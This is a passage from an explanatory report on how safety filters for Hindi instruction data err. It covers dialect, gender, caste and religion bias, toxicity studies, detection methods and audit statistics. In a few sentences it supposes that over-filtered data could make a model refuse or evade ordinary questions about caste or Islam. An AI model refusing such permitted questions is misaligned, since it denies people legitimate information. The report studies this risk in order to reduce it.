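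Real data can be this lopsided. For *HateDay* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues had annotators label 240,000 tweets randomly chosen from all those posted on one day in September 2022. On average 0.7% were hateful, but the share in the sample from India was 1.7%, close to the invented 2%. Curated instruction data probably contains less hate, which would make $k$ larger.

The detectors' mean average precision, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Even the best detector for each language or country never had precision and recall above 50% at the same time. The detectors date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better.

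### Whose text do filters remove?

So far, every harmless pair has counted the same. In practice, filters remove text by or about some people much more often than text by or about others.

The clearest early evidence on wrong removals comes from C4, a large English web corpus whose developers dropped every page containing a word from a list of "bad" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this filter removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are approximate because a model trained on tweets estimated each document's dialect. Only about 31% of the removed documents were largely sexual, and others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

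In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on English web pages. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find the gender and origin of the people named on each page, then counted how many mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" groups include some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions removed by the five filters that target harmful content.

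| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of mostly sexual words | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (a classifier) | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Four of the five filters removed more mentions of women than of men from the same group, with differences ranging from slight to clear. Perspective API removed both at almost the same rate. These are removal rates, not error rates, and some of the removed text may have been what the filters were meant to catch. Among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor.

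The other two filters kept pages that resembled either Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit. The Wikipedia one kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that the other filters had flagged as toxic. The Reddit one kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Both therefore raised the share of flagged sentences in the data. PARAM-1's developers scored quality with a language model instead, which may work better, but a pair can score highly and still be unsafe.

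In a follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guard models flagged.

Those figures probably overstate the tools' overall error rate, because the team picked many sentences because the tools disagreed on them. The students agreed moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.46. They also read each sentence without its surrounding text, and an advertisement for an escort service may seem less harmful to a student than to a developer choosing training data.

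The audit also found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. The comparison included only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so these are not rates for ordinary text. The audit covered only English and did not test religion or caste.

Removing text about a group can make a model worse at writing about that group. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective API. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more for text about female actors. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted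 that text best.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found a similar effect with methods that make an existing model less toxic. One method raised the model's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words like "gay" or "Muslim".

They blame the labelled data that all these methods rely on, where toxic text often names minority groups. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English also mistake it for abuse. The models in both studies are old and small, but today's developers still train filters on data with the same problem.

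### Caste and religion

PARAM-1's developers set out to remove "casteist" text. A filter for such text should remove a claim that people of some castes are unfit for skilled work, and keep a lesson on Article 17 of India's constitution, which abolished untouchability. But the lesson may well contain more of the words that trigger the filter than the claim does. The same is true of a summary of B. R. Ambedkar's *Annihilation of Caste*, or advice to someone whose employer has used a caste slur.

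Annotators can also find it hard to tell casteist comments from criticism of caste privilege. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), which labels aggression and bias in Indian social media posts, defines a casteist comment as one that targets a person's caste identity and discriminates against them because of it. One example is a Hinglish remark that nearly all the top ministers in the central government are "15 percent" people. The dataset translates this as people who benefit from a 15% quota. But anti-caste politicians also use "15 percent" for the upper castes, and on that reading the writer is complaining that upper castes dominate the government. A filter trained on this label could learn to remove criticism of caste privilege.

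People who describe their own experience of discrimination face a similar problem. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) cites evidence that moderation tools confuse people who recount racist remarks with people who make them. Tonneau and colleagues also found that many of the harmless tweets their detectors scored highest only mentioned hate speech. The classifier used for *DisCGen* (2023) often labelled harmless text on sensitive topics as hate speech, despite an overall F1 of 91%.

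Filters can avoid this mistake, at least in simple sentences. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, built 72 pairs of Hinglish sentences about misogyny. In each pair, someone calls a woman a slur in one sentence, and the other sentence says that calling a woman by that slur is wrong. A rule that flags every slur gets half of the 144 sentences right.

The best of five small classifiers reached 93% accuracy with the slurs hidden and on sentence patterns it had not seen in training. It flagged none of the condemnations but missed 14 of the 72 insults. A leading language model made no mistakes, though it may have helped to write the test. The test sentences come from templates, and real condemnations of casteism are rarely as explicit as "calling a woman this is wrong".

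A modest overall false positive rate can hide heavy losses on one topic. Suppose 5,000 of the 490,000 harmless Hindi pairs in the worked example are about caste, and the filter wrongly removes 60% of them. If it also removes about 7.5% of the other harmless pairs, its overall false positive rate is still 8%, but the developer has lost 3,000 of the 5,000 pairs that could teach the model to discuss caste sensibly.

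Such a filter can even make the remaining text on caste more harmful on average. Filtering changes the odds that a pair is harmful as follows:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{after}} = \text{odds}_{\text{before}} \times \frac{1-r}{1-f}$$

If $f$ is larger than $r$ for a topic, the odds go up. Suppose the data also has 500 harmful pairs about caste, and the filter catches 55% of them. It leaves 225 harmful pairs and 2,000 harmless ones, so the harmful share rises from 9.1% to 10.1%. This could happen if much of the harmful text is polite, like the advice to marry within one's caste, while the harmless text quotes slurs to explain them.

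The same risk applies to religion. Xu and colleagues mention Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. If a Hindi filter treats the word मुसलमान ("Muslim") as a warning sign, a model trained on the filtered data could explain Diwali well but avoid questions about Ramadan.

Political content may be harder still, because people disagree about whether it is harmful. In the 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues, nearly 23% of the sentences that no filter had flagged but Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe were in its category for politically sensitive topics. The students wanted to keep 54 sentences because they expressed political viewpoints, and remove 17 because they were politically slanted. One sentence they wanted to keep contained the accusation that the US Democratic Party let in foreigners to win votes. Many developers would rather not train a model to write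 that, but a model trained without examples of the claim may be worse at answering questions about it.

### What do harmful pairs do to the model?

A harmful response in the fine-tuning data directly trains the model to write similar ones. Dan and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small amount of toxic data in one language weakened a model's safety in others. Harmful pairs that a weak Hindi filter misses could therefore make the model's English answers less safe too.

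A developer can't infer from that finding how much harm the 4,500 missed pairs would do. The researchers fine-tuned on toxic data on purpose, while the missed pairs make up 1% of the Hindi data and are mixed with hundreds of thousands of good examples, some of which may be refusals. Their effect probably also depends on what they contain, but a rude joke and a call for violence each count as one false negative.

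A model can become less safe after fine-tuning even if the filter missed nothing. Dan and colleagues describe a case where teaching a model a new low-resource language made it worse at refusing harmful requests, although the training data contained nothing harmful. To separate this effect from the effect of missed items, a developer would have to fine-tune one copy of the model on the filtered data and another on a version of that data that people had checked by hand.

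There is better evidence on how the amount of toxic text matters in pretraining. Welbl and colleagues gave each of their models harmless prompts and sampled 25 continuations per prompt.

| Share of C4 documents kept | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 44% |
| 85% | 28% |
| 57% | 20% |
| 22% | 17% |

Removing the first 15% of documents produced most of the benefit. Removing another 63% lowered the rate by only 11 more points and left the model about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

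Perspective API both filtered the documents and scored the continuations, which could exaggerate the improvement. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, they judged that most of the continuations Perspective API scored as highly toxic were harmless. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". At that point, a developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the score would mostly be removing harmless text.

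Instruction data might show the same diminishing returns, since the worst examples are usually the easiest to detect, but none of these studies tests that in Hindi.

### Should developers remove everything doubtful?

The argument for removing all doubtful pairs is that training on a harmful response can damage a model's answers to unrelated requests, while one more harmless pair among a million may add almost nothing. A developer can also have a language model write new pairs to replace the lost ones. This argument works best when the wrong removals are spread evenly across topics. If they are concentrated on caste or Islam, the remaining pairs don't make up for the lost ones, and a model that writes replacements may avoid the same topics.

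Others think developers already remove too much. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommends against using word lists to filter web text. For instruction data, developers often keep harmful requests instead of removing them, and pair them with good answers to teach the model how to respond. Khan and colleagues did this for IndicAlign-Toxic.

That approach still needs a filter, but one that judges each response in light of the request. It also needs harmless requests on the same topics. If nearly every Hindi pair that mentions caste ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse any question about caste.

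Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, propose leaving some toxic text in the pretraining data. They argue that a model has to learn what toxicity is before later training can suppress it. They trained models with a billion parameters on C4 and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for its abuse. They kept the amount of C4 text fixed and varied 4chan's share from 0% to 25%.

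They expected that a model trained with few toxic examples would represent toxicity in much the same way as unrelated concepts, so that suppressing one would disturb the others. To test this, they measured how well a simple classifier could detect toxic text from the models' internal activations. The classifier was slightly but significantly more accurate for the model trained with 25% 4chan text than for the one trained with none.

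The team then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives Perspective API's average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for responses to two sets of English prompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
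| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |

The model trained on 4chan text started out more toxic than the one that wasn't, but it ended up much less toxic after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. The same happened with steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. After ordinary instruction fine-tuning, the two models' toxicity differed by only about two points.

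For most treatments, the benefit stopped growing at around 10% to 15% 4chan text. Li and colleagues say the best amount has to be found by experiment, but they also call their result a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic pretraining data. That claim is too strong for a result from small English models trained on about 20 billion tokens. A model trained on 4chan text would also be more toxic if someone used it without any of the later treatments.

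Two other results support the weaker claim that filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study in which filtering had this effect and also lowered scores on most types of question answering. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, a toxicity classifier built on a model trained on strictly filtered data had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on a model trained on unfiltered data.

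### What carries over to instruction data

Li and colleagues' result is not a reason to keep toxic responses in instruction data. Their method depends on a later stage to suppress what the model learned from 4chan. Instruction fine-tuning is often that stage, and toxic responses in its data work against the suppression. If it is the last stage, nothing afterwards would correct the damage.

A model may still need to recognise abuse. A request could quote a Hindi comment and ask whether it is casteist, and the response could explain why. The model would learn to describe the abuse without being trained to write it. This should help with ambiguous words like छक्का, but Li and colleagues didn't test such examples.

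The findings on whose text filters remove should carry over more easily, because developers run similar word lists and classifiers on pretraining and fine-tuning data. The effects on the model may differ. PARAM-1 was trained on 1.52 trillion Hindi tokens in the first phase of pretraining alone, so losing 3,000 fine-tuning pairs about caste wouldn't erase what it learned about the subject. The loss would more likely affect how it answers. For example, it might refuse a student's question about untouchability or give a vague reply.

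## What reduces the errors, and how can a filter be checked?

Researchers have tried several ways to improve abuse detection in languages like Hindi, but mostly on social media posts and sometimes for a different task. A developer who uses one of these methods to filter instruction data still has to check the result, which a small team can do with a few thousand labels.

### Giving a language model the word list

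When a text contains a listed word, a developer can show a language model the text and the matched word and have it judge the word in context, instead of deleting the text automatically. The list still flags slurs the model may not know.

In *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with four models in 15 languages. The models rewrote toxic comments in neutral language rather than deciding which ones to remove. One prompt just asked the model to detoxify the comment. The other named the toxic words that a program had found in the comment and told the model to remove them. The Hindi list of toxic words had only 133 entries, compared with 141,000 for Russian.

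The scores below run from 0 to 1. They combine how non-toxic the rewrite is, how well it keeps the meaning, and how fluent it is, which the team measures by text overlap.

| Model | Hindi, no list | Hindi, with list | Romanised Hindi, no list | Romanised Hindi, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| mT5, fine-tuned | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
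| Aya-101, fine-tuned | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest model in Hindi, improved a lot with the list. Its score of 0.01 without the list may be partly due to a bad prompt, since the team machine-translated the prompts into Hindi. A second version of Aya-101, with lighter fine-tuning, scored slightly lower in Hindi with the list (0.24) than without it (0.26).

Unlike the other prompt, the one with the list also told the model to keep the meaning and style of the original. With this longer prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's average score across all 15 languages rose from 0.74 to 0.85 for keeping the meaning, but fell from 0.82 to 0.74 for removing toxicity. The longer prompt seems to have made the model edit more lightly, which doesn't help with filtering.

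Every comment in the test was toxic, so the results don't show whether a list causes false positives. A list could easily cause them if छक्का was labelled toxic in the prompt before the model read the cricket report. Giving the model both meanings and asking it which one fits would be safer, but El Attar and colleagues didn't test that.

A better list of toxic words may not be enough for romanised Hindi. Shah, Shah and Kale (2025), in *Team Pratham at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, built one by hand because existing lists missed many slurs in Latin letters. They used it to delete or mask any toxic words left after a model rewrote each comment. Their system still scored 0.339 on romanised Hindi, the lowest of its 15 languages, and 0.631 on Hindi in Devanagari.

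### Adding a few well-chosen Hindi labels

The first few hundred labels in a language help far more than the next few thousand. When Röttger and colleagues fine-tuned a Hindi encoder on tweets in 2022, its macro F1 on similar tweets was 0.47 with 20 labels, 0.55 with 200 and 0.60 with 2,000. They fitted this curve to the results:

$$F = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln N$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled tweets, and every doubling of $N$ adds the same amount on this curve. Between 20 and 2,000 labels, the Hindi encoder gained an average of about 2 points per doubling. Going from 1,000 tweets to 2,000 adds about as much as going from 20 to 40, but takes 1,000 new labels instead of 20. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small set first, measuring the improvement and then deciding whether to continue.

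But a classifier that called all of these tweets harmless would also score 0.47, so the encoder had learned almost nothing from 20 labels. On the Hindi HateCheck statements, it scored 0.23 whether it was trained on 20, 200 or 2,000 labels, which is again the score for flagging nothing.

Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval*, stretched a few labels further by borrowing similar examples from other languages. Their method has four steps:

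1. Convert about 266,000 labelled posts in other languages into vectors.
2. Convert the few labelled Hindi tweets in the same way.
3. Find the posts whose vectors are closest to those of the Hindi tweets.
4. Fine-tune a multilingual encoder on the Hindi tweets and the retrieved posts together.

The table shows macro F1, in percent, on other tweets from the same Hindi dataset. The last column shows results for the earlier method, which starts by fine-tuning on 20,000 English examples.

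| Hindi labels | Hindi only | With 200 retrieved posts | With 2,000 retrieved posts | English first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46.9 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 54.9 |
| 200 | 52.2 | 54.7 | 56.8 | 57.5 |
| 2,000 | 57.1 | 60.2 | 60.5 | 58.0 |

Retrieval came close to the earlier method with a tenth as much borrowed data, and beat it when there were 2,000 Hindi labels. The comparison slightly favours the earlier method, because Ghorbanpour and colleagues tried that method with three English datasets and reported the best result. Two-thirds of their retrieval pool was English and none of it was Urdu. A pool with Urdu posts might do better, because Urdu transferred to Hindi far better than English did in Bokaei and colleagues' tests. Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested only on tweets like those in the training data, so their results don't show whether retrieval fixes the failure on HateCheck.

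Choosing which Hindi examples to label may also help. In *Sociocultural knowledge is needed for selection of shots in hate speech detection*, Maronikolakis, Köksal and Schütze (2024) had four people in India list slurs, names of targeted groups and ordinary words that often appear in hateful posts. One entry is the English word "peaceful", which some people use as a slur for Muslims. The researchers then picked training tweets that contained listed terms and filled the remaining places at random.

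A classifier trained on 96 tweets chosen this way scored 0.52 on the Hindi HateCheck statements, compared with 0.46 for one trained on 96 random tweets. Random guessing would score about 0.48. Training on all 128 available tweets, including the 96 chosen ones, lowered the score to 0.44. This drop from adding 32 tweets suggests that scores from training sets this small depend heavily on a few examples. Röttger and colleagues reached 0.57 by training on difficult English examples and then on 20 random Hindi tweets, though with a different model.

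Letting the classifier choose which examples to label does not clearly help. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, trained classifiers to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. None of the four methods they tried for picking the most informative comments to label reliably beat picking at random. However, a language model had already narrowed the pool to comments about immigration, which left less to gain from careful selection.

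For an instruction-data filter, the most useful examples to add are probably harmless uses of ambiguous words, taken from the same kinds of text that the filter will check. A developer could search the instruction data for साला and label a few dozen family puzzles, where it means "brother-in-law", along with the insults.

### Training on romanised and mixed text

A developer can convert labelled Devanagari examples into Latin letters and train the filter on both versions. Copying a label to a converted example is safer than copying it to a translation, because the words stay the same. The developer could train a converter on the 1.8 million Hindi transliteration pairs in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali*.

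Kabir and colleagues built BanglaShield's training data in this way. They kept all three versions of a prompt in the same set, either training or test, so that the classifier wasn't tested on a romanised copy of a prompt it had trained on in Bangla script. BanglaShield's strong results are hard to interpret because its safe prompts were so easy to recognise. Training on several spellings of each word might help with real messages, which are probably spelled less regularly than machine-romanised text.

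Training on real code-mixed text helps mainly when the alternative is training on English. *Neither Here Nor There* (2026) compares training languages for two Hindi–English encoders on sentiment classification (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). The table gives the encoders' scores on code-mixed text.

| Training text | Hing-mBERT | Hing-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Code-mixed | 0.72 | 0.71 |
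| Hindi | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| English | 0.55 | 0.62 |

For sentiment, training on Hindi was nearly as good as training on code-mixed text. The gap could be wider for toxicity because a single romanised slur may decide the label, whereas several words often indicate the sentiment.

### Using one step to nominate and another to decide

When a word list or another fast first step picks pairs for a slower model or a native speaker to check, it needs high recall, but many false positives are acceptable.

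Suppose a two-step filter is applied to the invented set of 10,000 pairs, 200 of which are harmful. The first step flags 90% of the harmful pairs and 20% of the harmless ones, which makes 2,140 pairs to check. If the second step confirms 90% of the flagged harmful pairs and wrongly confirms 10% of the flagged harmless ones, the filter removes 162 harmful pairs and 196 harmless ones. Its precision is 45%, compared with 8% for the first step alone, and its recall is 81%.

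Hakimi and colleagues used this design. They first used Llama 3.3 70B to select the comments about immigration, which cut about 278,000 comments to 26,000. They then asked GPT-5.2 whether each remaining comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. They counted a comment as hostile only if both answers were yes.

Splitting the single broad question into two made a large difference for some topics. GPT-5.2 went from flagging 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition to flagging 34%, within a percentage point of the human rate. For comments about border control, its rate was still 49 percentage points above the human rate. Overall, human labellers agreed with only 61% of its "hostile" labels, up from 49% with the single question.

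The same approach might work for caste. A model could first classify whether a pair mentions caste, then whether the response demeans anyone because of their caste. A lesson on the abolition of untouchability mentions caste but demeans no one, so the filter would keep it. None of these studies tested this in Hindi.

Sending only the uncertain cases to a native speaker is risky because the reviewer never sees the mistakes a classifier makes with high confidence. Hakimi and colleagues also trained small classifiers, some on human labels and some on labels from language models. Those trained on human labels made 2% to 14% of their mistakes with a confidence above 0.9, compared with 11% to 39% for those trained on language-model labels.

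### Setting a threshold for each language

A score is calibrated if it matches the real chance of harm, so that 80% of texts scoring 0.8 are harmful. Suppose that keeping a harmful pair costs $c_m$ and losing a harmless one costs $c_l$. Removing a pair is worthwhile if its chance $p$ of being harmful satisfies

$$p > \frac{c_l}{c_l + c_m}$$

If missing a harmful pair is five times as bad as losing a harmless one, the filter should remove any pair whose probability of being harmful is above one in six. The same cutoff would work in every language if the scores were calibrated, but Dan and colleagues report calibration failures in language models used as toxicity detectors. A score of 0.6 may therefore correspond to a different probability of harm in Hindi than in English.

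In the earlier invented set of 500,000 Hindi pairs, 10,000 of them harmful, the filter had a recall of 55% and a false positive rate of 8%. Suppose its threshold was 0.6, and that raising it to 0.85 lowers recall to 35% and the false positive rate to 2%. The last column counts each missed harmful pair as five harmless pairs wrongly removed.

| Hindi threshold | Harmful pairs kept | Harmless pairs removed | Total cost |
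|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| 0.6 | 4,500 | 39,200 | 61,700 |
| 0.85 | 6,500 | 9,800 | 42,300 |

With a threshold of 0.6, filtering is worse than not filtering. Raising the threshold to 0.85 makes it better than not filtering, even though the filter then misses 2,000 more harmful pairs. Only about 6% of the pairs that score between the two thresholds are harmful, well below one in six.

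To find the right threshold, the developer needs labelled pairs from the instruction data, with separate samples for Devanagari and romanised Hindi. No threshold can fix a classifier that often scores praise of a group higher than a slur. There is also little direct evidence that setting thresholds this way reduces errors. Setu, a pipeline for cleaning Indian-language text, has separate thresholds for its word lists, but its developers published no error rates for them.

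### What has been tested on instruction data?

In the experiments above, only Kabir and colleagues used text like the requests in instruction data. The experiments on lexicon prompts, few-label methods and the two-step design used social media posts or short test statements. The German comments had a median length of 14 words. None of these tests included a toxic request followed by a good refusal, the case where a fine-tuning filter can do the most damage.

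*IndicGuard* provides some evidence, from both requests and responses, on whether training on more languages improves a Hindi filter. The filter's F1 on Hindi requests stayed between 0.836 and 0.842 whether the team trained it on Hindi alone or on 11 languages together. Most of the data in the other languages was a translation of the same examples, so it probably added little new information.

### Auditing a filter

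To estimate both kinds of error, a small team could do the following:

1. Save every pair the safety filter removes, along with its score or the rule it triggered.
2. Sort the removed and kept pairs into English, Devanagari Hindi, romanised Hindi and mixed text.
3. Draw a random sample of removed pairs and one of kept pairs from each group, with extra pairs that contain ambiguous words.
4. Shuffle the samples together and hide the filter's decisions.
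5. Have at least three native speakers label each request and response using a written definition of harm.
6. Weight the results by the size of each group.

A check of a filter has to include the pairs it kept, because every false negative is among them. A filter could remove the same pairs from two datasets but leave 100 harmful pairs in one and 10,000 in the other, and a sample of the removed pairs would not show the difference.

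Suppose the team audits the Hindi filter at its original threshold of 0.6, which removed 44,700 pairs and kept 455,300. The labellers find 49 harmful pairs among 400 removed ones, for a precision of about 12%, and 10 harmful pairs among 1,000 kept ones. The Wilson interval, which works well for rare events, gives a range for the true share of harmful pairs among those kept:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

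With $\hat{p} = 0.01$, $n = 1{,}000$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the range is 0.54% to 1.83%. The filter therefore missed between about 2,500 and 8,300 harmful pairs. Based on the removed sample, it caught about 5,500, so its recall could be from 40% to 69%. Uncertainty about the 5,500 would widen this range a little.

The false positive rate is much easier to estimate precisely. In the same audit, it is between about 7.7% and 8.2%, because the sample of removed pairs is enough to estimate how many harmless pairs the filter lost. To halve the width of the range for missed pairs, the team would need to label about 4,000 kept pairs instead of 1,000.

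A filter can miss many items even when a sample check finds none. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check 500 of the comments that their first step had excluded, and it found none about immigration. When a sample of $n$ items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, or 0.6% here. At that rate, the first step would have missed about 1,500 comments among the 252,000 it excluded. By comparison, GPT-5.2 flagged 5,651 of the remaining comments as hostile. The team acknowledges that human labels would make the check stronger.

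Oversampling ambiguous words requires a correction. Suppose 5% of the kept pairs contain a word from a list of ambiguous terms, and the team labels 500 of those and 500 others. It finds 40 harmful pairs in the first group and 3 in the second. Simply adding them up gives 4.3%, but the correct estimate weights each group by its real size:

$$0.05 \times \frac{40}{500} + 0.95 \times \frac{3}{500} \approx 0.0097$$

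This overall figure is no more precise than one from a simple random sample of 1,000 pairs, but the estimate for pairs with ambiguous words is better, with a 95% range of 6% to 11%. A simple random sample would include only about 50 such pairs, and if 4 of them were harmful, the range would be 3% to 19%.

Labelling mistakes matter most in the kept sample. If the labellers wrongly marked 1% of harmless pairs as harmful, they would add about 10 false cases to the 10 real ones and double the estimate of missed harm. The team should therefore reread every kept pair that was marked harmful.

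Clear questions also help labellers agree. In Hakimi and colleagues' first pilot, labellers answered one broad question and scored only 0.175 for agreement. With the two-question version, agreement was 0.43 to 0.49, though on a different measure. An expert who relabelled 120 comments agreed with the majority on 88%.

They paid about 8 cents per label. At that rate, three labels for each of 1,400 instruction pairs would cost about $350, though the price may be higher because the pairs take longer to read than TikTok comments.

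### What a dataset report should disclose

For others to judge a filter, the report should include:

- the definition of harmful content, with borderline examples, and whether the filter judged the request, the response or both;
- the word lists, classifier versions, full prompts and thresholds for each language and script;
- the number of pairs before and after each step, by language, script and source, with safety removals counted separately from quality removals;
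- the number of refusals and of pairs about caste and religion before and after filtering;
- the audit's sampling method and sample sizes, both error rates with their ranges, and how often the labellers agreed.

Some teams may not want to publish a list of slurs. Maronikolakis and colleagues considered the risk of publishing their own list and judged it minimal because the terms are already in wide use. Publishing counts and error rates carries no such risk. Pundalik and colleagues could still publish these figures for PARAM-1 if they kept the pairs their filter removed.
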